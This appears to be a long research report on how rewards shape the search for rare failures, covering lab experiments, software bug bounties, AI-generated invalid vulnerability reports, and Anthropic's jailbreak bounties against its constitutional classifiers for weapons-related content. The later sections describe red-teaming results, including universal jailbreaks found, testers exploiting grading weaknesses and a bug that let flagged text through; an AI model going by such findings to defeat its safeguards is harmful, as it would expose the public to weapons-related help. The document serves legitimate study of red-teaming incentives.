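People offered a 1% chance of $1 scored 6.6% lower than people guaranteed one cent, although the two offers are worth the same on average. They scored barely higher than people guaranteed a tenth of a cent. With groups this large, the 6.6% shortfall is too big to be due to chance, but the smaller shortfall for the 50% gamble could be.

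Before seeing the results, 208 academics had predicted the scores, and half expected the 1% gamble to produce higher scores than the certain cent. Earlier estimates of probability weighting, mostly from choices between lotteries, gave them some reason to expect this. DellaVigna and Pope averaged those estimates and found that people treated a 1% chance as if it were about 6%, which would have produced a score of about 2,142. But they also found four earlier studies that paid people for completing a survey or test, offering either a certain payment or a small chance of a larger one with the same average value. On average, the gamble did slightly worse in those studies too, by 0.09 of a standard deviation.

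### Why the results may differ

The Tilburg students took much less risk than a "10% chance" suggests. One round always counted, so a student who solved ten sums in every round would earn €25 whichever round was drawn. In every group, a separate draw decided whether each student was paid for the sums or the gambles. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, one person in 100 won about $19, and the other 99 got only their $1.

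González-Jiménez's explanation therefore depends on the students treating each round as a separate 10% gamble. Other experiments suggest that people do treat randomly paid tasks this way. If the students had considered all ten rounds together, they would have had about as much reason to work as the piece-rate group, and the two groups should have done about equally well. The higher output supports González-Jiménez's assumption, but students may also have worked harder because €2.50 seemed like a lot for adding five numbers.

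The size of the chance may also matter. People might overrate a 10% chance but dismiss a 1% chance, especially when the work is brief and the prize is modest. Alternatively, the Mechanical Turk workers may have overrated the 1% chance but cared much less about each extra dollar of a larger prize. DellaVigna and Pope could make this explanation fit their data only by assuming that the value of extra money falls unrealistically fast.

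Developers should give more weight to the Mechanical Turk result. Its groups were more than ten times larger, and most people in the 1% group won nothing, as most bounty hunters do. Its odds are also closer to those of a search for a rare failure, which in the running example has about a 2% chance of success in 100 hours. A developer shouldn't assume that testers will accept less than the break-even prize because long odds excite them.

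### When effort changes the odds

In both experiments, working harder raised the amount people could win but did not change their chance of winning it. With a bounty, by contrast, the prize is fixed, and an extra hour of search raises the chance of getting it.

Probability weighting can make people too eager for a small chance at a prize while undervaluing work that would improve that chance. The Tilburg students treated a 10% chance as 25% and a 30% chance as 36%, so an increase of 20 percentage points felt like an increase of 11.

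González-Jiménez also fitted a curve that matches the students' choices better than the straight line behind those figures. For a true chance *p*, it gives:

*perceived chance = e^(−0.842 × (−ln p)^0.285)*

Suppose the tester in the running example plans a whole search at once and perceives chances according to this curve. Each extra hour seems more valuable than it is until the total chance of success reaches about 3%, which takes about 160 hours. After that, each hour seems less valuable than it is. Probability weighting would then make testers more willing to start a search but also lead them to give up too early. Testers who decide one hour at a time, however, may overrate the tiny chance of success in every hour and carry on for too long.

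These calculations extend the curve to smaller chances than those González-Jiménez studied. For an actual chance of 1%, the curve gives a perceived chance of 27%, which is hard to reconcile with how little work the Mechanical Turk workers did for a 1% chance of a reward.

### Paying people to find errors

UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes an experiment in which effort did change the chance of being paid. Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq hired 500 people on Mechanical Turk to look for typos in a 500-word newspaper extract that contained ten. Workers earned a base payment if they found at least a quarter of the typos and a bonus if they found at least three quarters. The researchers varied both amounts at random.

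When the base payment was low, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36%, so a bonus ten times larger produced only 1.7 times as many thorough searches. When the base payment was $1, the same increase raised the share only from 34% to 37%.

A high base payment with a small bonus did almost as well as a low base payment with a large one. This is weak support for fixed pay, because workers had to find at least three typos to earn the base payment, which made it a smaller reward for an easier target. Many workers found no typos, and Kaynar and Siddiq could identify these workers only because they knew how many typos there were. A developer would know that number for planted failures but not for real ones.

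Each page had one typo for every 50 words. If errors were much rarer, the low-prevalence effect would also matter. Wolfe and co-authors reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A tester who reads a long run of harmless model answers can therefore miss more of the failures, even while working honestly.

A larger bounty can help with misses caused by carelessness, but it may do less for someone who is already trying hard. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards had a weaker effect than target frequency. Kaynar and Siddiq gave everyone the same number of typos, so their results can't show whether a bonus makes up for rarity. For tasks such as reading transcripts, developers have a reason to plant some harmful answers even if they already offer a large prize for real ones.

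### Ignoring early failures and rewarding later success

Adding numbers and pressing keys require no new ideas, but a tester has to decide whether to repeat attacks that have worked before or try something new that will probably fail. Economists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration.

In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso argued that ordinary performance pay discourages exploration. If workers earn a share of their results from the first day, every failed experiment costs them the money they would have made with a familiar method. A fixed wage removes this cost but gives them no financial reason to experiment well. Manso proposed a contract under which pay doesn't depend on results at first but does later. Early failures then cost workers nothing, and what they learn from them can raise their later pay.

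In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this argument with 379 people in a Harvard laboratory. Each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. After each period, they saw their profit and a piece of customer feedback. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district, and admitted to never having tried another location. The best location was beside the school, but it needed a different recipe, colour and price, so people who moved there without changing anything else did badly.

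The main comparison used three contracts, with profits converted here at the experiment's rate of 100 units to the dollar:

| Contract | People | Share of the first ten periods spent outside the business district | Share at the school in the final period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay of $0.50 a period | 51 | 60% | 60% | $1.02 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | $0.96 |
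| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | Over 80% | $1.11 |

People on Manso's contract explored most and made the highest profits, although they were paid less on average than people on the other two contracts. Even in the ten unpaid periods, they spent longer on each decision than people on fixed pay. Over the whole game, 82% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 55% of people on fixed pay.

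People who shared in all profits worked about as hard as those on Manso's contract, but they put that effort into refining the old manager's strategy. Those who showed the strongest dislike of risk in a separate test explored least. A bounty programme that pays for every minor failure could affect testers in the same way. They can earn a steady income from small variations on known attacks, and they give up some of that income every week they spend on an untested idea.

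People who were paid only for later profits might also have taken the contract as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to explore. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed both performance contracts to another 70 people, who rolled a die to find out which one they would get. Of those who got Manso's contract, 69% still finished at the school, the best location, even though they knew they had got their contract by chance.

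Two more groups worked under Manso's contract with a threat attached. If their total profit in the first ten periods was below $8, the game would end. They could avoid this by following the old manager's advice, and many did. In the first group, only 45% of those who stayed in the game finished at the school. In the second group, people who failed to reach $8 received $2.50 as compensation, and 65% of those who stayed in finished at the school. These percentages exclude people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included them, the benefit of compensation was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the threat still clearly reduced success.

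The threat resembles Clymer and colleagues' proposal to drop contractors who do much worse than their peers. A contractor whose job depends on finding failures this month has good reason to use attacks that are likely to succeed. If the developer wants new kinds of attack, it can protect contractors from dismissal for poor results early in a project, while still dismissing any whose logs show they aren't working.

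Manso's contract would suit few testers unchanged, because it pays nothing in the first half. Laboratory participants gave up perhaps half an hour's earnings and had a $10 attendance fee, but a tester on a six-month project would need a wage for the early months, with bounties starting later. The developer would also have to stop testers from saving early finds to claim bounties on them later.

The lemonade-stand task also gave participants more encouragement to explore than a tester may get. There was certainly a better strategy to find, and participants saw their profit and customer comments after each attempt. A tester looking for a universal jailbreak may not know whether one exists and may get no feedback. The early periods would then teach them less, and the prospect of a later reward would give them less reason to keep going. Researchers led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University have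 registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which uses the same task and was due to finish in April 2026.

### Bonuses for checking AI output

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, hired people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. In some versions of the task, workers could double their hourly pay by judging at least six sentences and getting at least 80% of them right.

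The bonus had no significant overall effect on accuracy, which the researchers measured on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker had found difficult. People working without AI help were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. Those who could see the search results and evidence the AI had gathered were 73.3% accurate without the bonus and 72.4% accurate with it.

Jain and colleagues did find one sign that the bonus made people more careful. It raised the accuracy of people working without the AI from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the AI had misjudged. This result was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The bonus did not stop people from trusting the AI too much, as those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did worse on these sentences than people who worked without it.

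The payment rule may partly explain this. A worker who is right 68% of the time has a 38% chance of reaching the 80% target after six sentences, but only a 7% chance after 36, which is about the number each person judged in the main experiments. The bonus depended heavily on luck for anyone who judged few sentences, and most average workers who judged many would have missed it. Paying for each additional correct answer would have given everyone a reason to be careful.

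People may also have lacked skill more than motivation. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, many of whom had by then practised the task, accuracy without AI help or a bonus had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Some weaker workers may have left the pool, but the improvement was much larger than any from the bonus.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried to reward independent thought directly. They start with a case in which a correct answer earns 6p and working it out takes 1p worth of a person's time. The person then does better to accept an AI's answer, even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. In their model, people can rely too much on AI without misjudging its ability, because the extra money they can expect from thinking is worth less than the time it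 takes.

The researchers tested two remedies on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. The maximum payment was £1.80 under all three payment schemes.

| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to answer themselves, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
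|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 17% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for answering themselves | 13% | 45% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for answering themselves when the AI was unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% |

With the flat 3p bonus, people almost stopped accepting the AI's answers, but many clicked the button to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's suggestion. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, since they also occurred in the group without a bonus. But matches were far more common with the bonus, and several participants said they had copied the AI's answers for the money. A developer that pays testers extra for "original" attacks could have the same problem, because a tester can make an old attack look new by rewording it.

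The bonus for difficult pictures was harder to exploit because it wasn't available when the AI was confident. On pictures that people usually classified better than the AI, accuracy was 57% with this bonus, 50% with no bonus and 48% with the flat bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that these differences, and those in overall accuracy, are statistically significant. But the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the largest gain on these pictures is about a quarter of one. An ordinary comparison between groups of 60 people could not reliably distinguish effects of that size from chance. The changes in how often people accepted or copied the AI's answers are much larger and more convincing.

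The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They classified an average of 23.6 pictures in the five minutes, compared with 25.4 without a bonus, and reported more mental strain. To use a similar bonus for testers, a developer would have to know which parts of its system most need human attention. For checking individual answers, the developer can use the AI's confidence as a guide, but a low-confidence score won't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of.

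## How do people in real bug bounty markets respond to rewards?

Unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, who work on a set task, bounty hunters pick their own targets, decide how long to search, and can switch to another company's programme at any time. Software bounties date back to 1995, but most of their records make it hard to tell what effect a larger reward has, because a company may raise its rewards when reports are already falling or when it launches a new product with many bugs.

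### What happened when Google tripled its top reward?

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the programme had hardly changed since 2013. The increase applied mainly to flaws in Google's most important services, while rewards for its least important sites stayed about the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Google Research, used the company's internal records to study the effect.

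The researchers counted the vulnerabilities that Google confirmed each month from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the reward increase and six months from July 2024 onwards. After removing duplicates and anything found through special grants or events, they had 957 bugs from 487 hunters. They also tracked 367 bugs from 199 hunters in two other Google programmes, covering product abuse and open-source software, where the posted rewards did not change. If bug hunting had become easier or more popular in general, the count should have risen in those programmes too.

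The average payment per bug in the main programme rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. The number of bugs rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, compared with an 11% rise in the comparison programmes. Dividing 37% by 177% gives a reward elasticity of about 0.21, so a 10% increase in payments was associated with roughly 2% more bugs.

Rewards had a different effect on reports of valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues measured a bug's value in three ways. Its tier depends on which service it affects, its severity depends on how dangerous the attack is, and "high merit" is a label Google's reviewers give to exceptionally good reports.

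| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Reward elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The figure of 7.24 comes from very few bugs. The monthly rates imply six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The figure is also high partly because it measures change relative to the low starting rate, so a tenfold rise counts as 900%. A logarithmic measure, which treats every doubling alike, keeps the three categories in the same order but much closer together, with elasticities of about 2.9 for top-tier bugs, 1.6 for high-merit reports and 0.3 for all bugs.

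The elasticities are also based on the amounts Google paid, and the average payment can change even when the posted rewards do not. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76%, presumably because hunters happened to report more valuable bugs.

### Did the larger reward cause the increase?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the monthly count jumped above its earlier trend in July 2024 or started to climb faster. The count of top-tier bugs did both, by more than chance would easily explain. For all bugs together, either change could have been due to chance.

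The overall increase also depends on cloud bugs. In October 2024, Google gave its cloud products their own bounty programme, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, though the numbers of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift towards more valuable bugs than for an increase in the total.

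Other explanations are possible. The number of undiscovered bugs in Google's software may have changed. Google also changed the columns of its reward table when it changed the amounts, and its reviewers assign the tiers, so part of the jump could come from changes in labelling. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in rewards at competing programmes during the period, but they could not check every company or broker who buys flaws privately.

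The count kept growing in 2025, but by then hunters had better AI tools and several other companies had raised their rewards. Top-tier and high-merit bugs became less frequent later that year, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones.

### Who found the extra bugs?

The larger reward did not bring in noticeably more successful newcomers. As before, most people who submitted a first report to Google never found a confirmed bug. But a few of the hunters who joined after July 2024 were very productive, and newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in earlier six-month periods. Existing hunters found fewer bugs in total than before, as usually happens when some leave. They still accounted for much of the rise in high-value bugs, which suggests they had turned to harder targets.

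Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing hunters into two types. Incidental hunters come across bugs while using Google's products and report them if the reward covers the trouble of writing them up, so paying them more makes little difference. Professionals hunt bugs for income and choose targets by the reward. A professional who needs $60,000 to break even on a difficult search won't start it for $31,337 but will for $101,010. When the reward passes the break-even point for several skilled people at once, the number of hard bugs reported can rise sharply.

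Some of Google's gain may have been a loss for other companies, since the productive newcomers may previously have looked for bugs in those companies' products. If every company had tripled its top reward at the same time, each would probably have seen a smaller response than Google did.

### What does a low elasticity mean?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found a similar overall figure in a much larger market. They analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to companies on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, which gave them access to private programmes as well as public ones. In their main estimate, which allows for a programme's age, industry, revenue and fame, doubling the average bounty goes with about 0.55 more valid reports a month. The median programme gets four a month, so the elasticity is about 0.2. Across their estimates, it ranges from 0.1 to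 0.2.

The two studies measure different things. Sridhar and Ng compared many programmes over several years and counted every valid report equally. If a hunter responds to a higher bounty by looking for one serious flaw instead of five trivial ones, that count goes down. Wang and colleagues followed a single programme through one large change and could separate valuable bugs from ordinary ones.

Sridhar and Ng say that their elasticity estimate is probably too low because they could not control for severity. They used outside events, such as news of data breaches, to separate cause from effect for some variables, but not for the bounty. So if companies raise bounties when bugs become scarce, the data will make bounties look less effective than they are.

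Even so, a low elasticity makes extra reports expensive. A company that raises its reward pays more for the bugs it would have received anyway, as well as for the additional ones. For a small increase:

*cost of one more find = reward × (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity)*

With an elasticity of 0.2, one more bug costs six times the current reward. Google's monthly bill, as implied by the averages, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. But each additional top-tier bug cost only about $17,600 in top-tier rewards, close to the average top-tier payment of $16,600, because there had been few such bugs before. A company that wants serious bugs should therefore raise the rewards for those and leave the others unchanged, which is roughly what Google did.

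Sridhar and Ng conclude from the low elasticity that hunters are "largely motivated by non-pecuniary factors". *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* goes further and infers that reputation, not the bounty, is the part of a hunter's compensation that matters. Hunters disagree. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated money the most important benefit, learning second, and reputation second to last. The study's statistical model gives a hunter about an 80% chance of ranking money above reputation.

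The survey and the elasticities are compatible, because a hunter can care a lot about money and still be unable to find more bugs when the bounty doubles. People may also understate how much they care about status. HackerOne staff told Sridhar and Ng that beginners pay little attention to price because they want experience, while the best hunters respond to it more. Google competes for established hunters by paying some of them a retainer plus bonuses for results.

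### Uneven earnings and the pull of new programmes

The best hunters matter so much because they find a large share of the bugs. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hunters make nearly 40% of valid submissions. Maillart and colleagues saw a similarly uneven pattern in the number of bugs each person found in a programme. Among the more productive hunters, about a third of those who found at least a given number of bugs found at least twice that number.

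Incomes are uneven too. Of the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' rating survey who reported their yearly bounty income, 29% made less than $1,000 and 78% made less than $30,000, while 10% made at least $75,000. The researchers recruited most of these people through public records of successful reports, so the survey largely misses hunters who never found anything. More than half worked under ten hours a week. Several interviewees said they kept a full-time job because bounty income was too irregular to live on.

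Hunters can make that income steadier by continuing to change programmes. Maillart and colleagues estimate that each time the number of bugs a hunter has found in one programme doubles, the expected payoff falls by about 27%, before counting the cost of the search. The expected payoff rises by about 14% with each doubling of a hunter's total finds across all programmes. By the sixteenth week of a typical programme, hunters find bugs at about a third of the first week's rate.

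It is less clear whether new programmes draw hunters away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each new public programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng object that causation could run the other way, since companies may be more likely to join a platform when its existing programmes are doing well. After trying to correct for this and adding private programmes, they found no statistically significant effect. Sridhar's earlier Stanford thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes reduced reports to existing ones, so the answer seems to depend on the data and method.

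Researchers agree more that programmes get fewer reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng estimate that programmes at the 75th percentile of age receive about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. A company can offset some of this decline by opening more of its software to hunters. Maillart and colleagues also suggest drawing attention to major updates and temporarily raising rewards when the updates come out.

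Half of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed preferred newer programmes, mostly because they expected more undiscovered bugs there. Six preferred older ones, some because the staff had more practice handling reports.

### What is a posted prize worth to a hunter?

In the rating survey, the most important factor in hunters' choice of programme was its scope, meaning the systems and types of bug it covers. The reward came second. Seven interviewees said the table of bounties was a poor guide to what they would earn. Three looked mainly at the payments for minor and medium bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Another preferred a programme with modest rewards whose product they knew well, because they expected to find more bugs there.

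Bug hunters also have to consider how a company will handle a valid report. The two most serious problems in the survey were slow or missing replies and disappointing decisions, such as a company downgrading a bug and paying less than the hunter expected. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees described disagreements over how a company had judged a report. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described companies asking for more information, fixing the bug, lowering its severity and then not replying.

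The survey gives only the hunters' side, and nine interviewees said hunters were partly to blame for poor communication, for example because they wrote unclear reports. A company can also disappoint an honest hunter without cheating. Google's posted rewards are maximums, and its reviewers adjust them for how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. Google may also close a report because its own staff had already found the bug, which a hunter usually can't check. Four interviewees said that when their report was a duplicate, it helped if the company added them to the original report, even without payment, because this showed that the earlier report existed.

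The effect on a prize is easy to calculate. Suppose a bug has a posted reward of $10,000. There is a 20% chance that the company will reject the report as a duplicate or out of scope. If it accepts the report, there is a 50% chance that it will lower the severity and pay $4,000. The find is then worth:

*0.8 × (0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $4,000) = $5,600*

Hunters who expect the company to use its discretion will either want a posted reward nearly 80% higher or stay away, so the company gains little by using it.

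Delay makes the problem worse, because until a bug is resolved, other hunters can find the same flaw and earn nothing for it. The median programme in Sridhar and Ng's data took 52 days to resolve a bug. But slow programmes did not clearly receive fewer reports. In the estimate that compares each programme with itself over time, a resolution time 30 days shorter is associated with about one more report a month, but the margin of error includes no effect. Hunters may complain about delays and still submit, or the data may be too noisy to show a drop in reports.

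Hunters have limited ways to contest a decision. HackerOne and similar platforms offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule the company, which is also the customer that pays them. Eight interviewees were unhappy with mediation, while five had found it useful, mainly for explaining technical points. Two said they sometimes don't report a possible bug because they expect an argument about scope. Companies don't know about the reports hunters withhold, so they can underestimate how many they lose by having a reputation for harsh decisions.

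### Cheaper search, more reports

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI tools were about to change the market. If a tool lets a hunter do ten hours of searching in one and costs little to run, the necessary prize in the break-even formula falls by a factor of ten, from $300,000 to $30,000 in the running example.

Software shows signs of a change on this scale. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, after it began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). These numbers show how much easier it has become to find flaws, but not how hunters respond to bounties.

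AI also made it very easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool that billions of devices use and a small team maintains. It began offering bounties in 2019 and had received 415 reports by early 2024, according to CNews' *Разработчик суперпопулярной утилиты для Linux перестал выплачивать деньги* (2026). Of those, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 described other bugs, and the remaining two thirds were useless.

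The project had paid a little over $70,000 by then, or about $1,100 per vulnerability. Its developers also had to read six or seven reports for each one. If each report took a developer three hours at $60 an hour, reading them cost slightly more than the bounties.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports in sixteen hours, none of which described a vulnerability. The project ended its bounty program at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

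Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up vulnerabilities have been practically gone since the spring. But the total number of reports did not stay low, and by October he was dealing with a flood of mostly accurate ones, all involving AI in some way. In his weekly newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he counted about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

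Curl now gets more useful reports without paying than it could handle when it paid for them. Searching now takes so much less effort that people are willing to do it without a bounty, whether to gain a reputation, test their tools or help, so this doesn't mean that rewards have no effect.

The invalid reports may have stopped because ending the bounty removed the reason to submit them, or because AI models improved during those months. Google's experience suggests that the money mattered. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, one of the two comparison programmes in the study by Wang and colleagues. According to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), Google said that the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Hunters could use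 the same AI models on both projects, but only Google was still paying. Two projects are too few to settle the question, especially as Google's programme covers far more software. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but it has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that even accurate reports take hours or days each to assess, and that better reports take longer. Different people running the same tools also report the same bugs. Under ordinary bounty rules, only the first person to report a bug would be paid, so as more people use a tool, each can expect to earn less from it. Many of the flaws are also unimportant because they involve odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

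Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that others can help assess and fix them. It still takes reports of high and critical flaws privately. Over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The new rule gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but the team accepted that risk because it could not keep up.

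Companies that still pay can restrict who may submit. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. Platforms can also make submitting more costly or difficult for everyone. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* warns that such measures also drive away honest hunters, and argues that larger bounties can't win them back because hunters respond so weakly to pay. But its elasticity estimate comes from Sridhar and Ng, who treated all valid reports alike and whose data end in January 2020. The people who find Google's top-tier bugs appear to respond much more strongly to money, so a company that makes submitting harder may still keep such hunters by paying more for serious finds.

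## What have AI developers paid outside testers, and what did they get for it?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on what it paid outside testers to look for one rare failure. Since 2024 it has run a series of bounties on its constitutional classifiers, AI models that read conversations and block content that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The main target in each bounty was a universal jailbreak, and testers could not be sure that one existed.

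### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic ran the first campaign over two months through HackerOne. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguard blocked them at least three times. The testers included university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers.

Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the model answered. An AI grader accepted an answer if it scored at least half as well for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the campaign, testers could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

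Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine got acceptable answers to more than six questions, but none to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester succeeded on six across all of their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000. Almost $3,000 was for answering surveys about hours worked, so the rest presumably went to partial successes.

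The reports Anthropic received reflected what its rules rewarded. Testers had no financial reason to seek more than half of the detail, and many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the safeguard. One report seemed to be a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker would not care which part had failed, so a bounty on a safeguard should also cover the software around it.

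The prototype was also far too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. The campaign showed that a very cautious safeguard could withstand this group of testers, but Anthropic still had to build a usable one.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a protected model through a website. Entrants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no prize until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

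In its report on the demonstration, Anthropic counts 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one level. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two:

| Winner | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels | $10,000 |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team | First universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | A jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal | Part of a further $25,000 |
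| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels without a universal jailbreak | Part of a further $25,000 |

Anthropic had not promised the extra $25,000, so the payment could not have made anyone search harder that week. It may have encouraged testers to trust the company in later campaigns.

The prizes may have helped produce these successes, but the entrants had also had several days to practise. They also had advantages a real attacker would lack. They could see at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the safeguard or investigate suspicious accounts during the week.

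The grader was fairly reliable. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. But a single answer could decide a $20,000 prize, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

### The later campaigns

Anthropic then raised its top prize to $25,000 and later to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports what testers found in four versions of the safeguard. In that paper, a find is "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, again with at least half the detail the unprotected model gives.

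| Version | Queries from testers | High-risk finds | Queries per find | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | Four, at half detail |
| Second version | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | One, at half detail |
| Third version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None at full detail |
| Version for public release | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None at half detail |

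Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the older design. The one against the second version took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version for public release, and the only high-risk find took 30 hours.

The last two versions may be equally strong. If testers found failures in the final version at the same rate as in the third, they would have about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries.

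For these two versions, Anthropic increased rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each answer at least 75% as detailed as the unprotected model's, which gave testers a reason to go beyond the minimum. Before testers started, Anthropic gave them old questions and grading guides to practise with. It also gave them direct access to the model instead of credits for using it, partly to prevent misuse of its platform.

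Under the new reward scale, Anthropic pays for what it most wants to find, but testers' income is less certain. All the money in the first bounty went to people who had not found a universal jailbreak. Someone who expects to find only partial failures now has less reason to take part, even though they might discover something better.

Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against the third version, using considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty had therefore missed existing failures, despite 569,000 queries.

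### What did an hour of search earn?

With payments for partial finds and surveys, testers in the first campaign earned an average of about $20 an hour. Anthropic could estimate the hours only roughly, so the average could be anywhere from $13 to $29. If the only payment had been one full prize of $15,000, the average would have been about $3 an hour over the estimated 4,720 hours.

| Campaign | Payment | Estimated hours | Average per hour |
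|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, if it had paid one full prize | $15,000 | 4,720 | $3 |
| First bounty, as paid | $95,000 | 4,720 | $20 |
| Public demonstration, counting the 339 who passed a level | $55,000 | 3,700 | $15 |
| Public demonstration, counting all users | $55,000 | Over 10,000 | Under $5.50 |
| Bounty on the release version, if it had paid one full prize | $35,000 | 1,736 | $20 |

Individual testers' pay also varied widely around these averages. Active testers in the first bounty worked about 26 hours each and earned about $520 on average, but many may have earned nothing. In the demonstration, only the winners earned anything.

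Contractors earn more per hour, judging by the $70 to $84 that Mercor advertises. At those rates, the 4,720 hours in the first bounty would have cost $330,000 to $396,000. Anthropic paid about a quarter of that, though it also had to select testers and judge their reports. Some testers presumably took part because they enjoyed the challenge, wanted experience or overestimated their chances. A developer can't count on such people to keep working for $20 an hour once failures become harder to find.

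Mercor's figure is an advertised rate for one type of contract, so specialists in biology or security may earn more or less. Feffer and colleagues found that incentives included fixed payments, prizes and appeals to help make AI safer. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that staff and outsiders spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5. Buying all of those hours at Mercor's rates would have cost $350,000 to $420,000.

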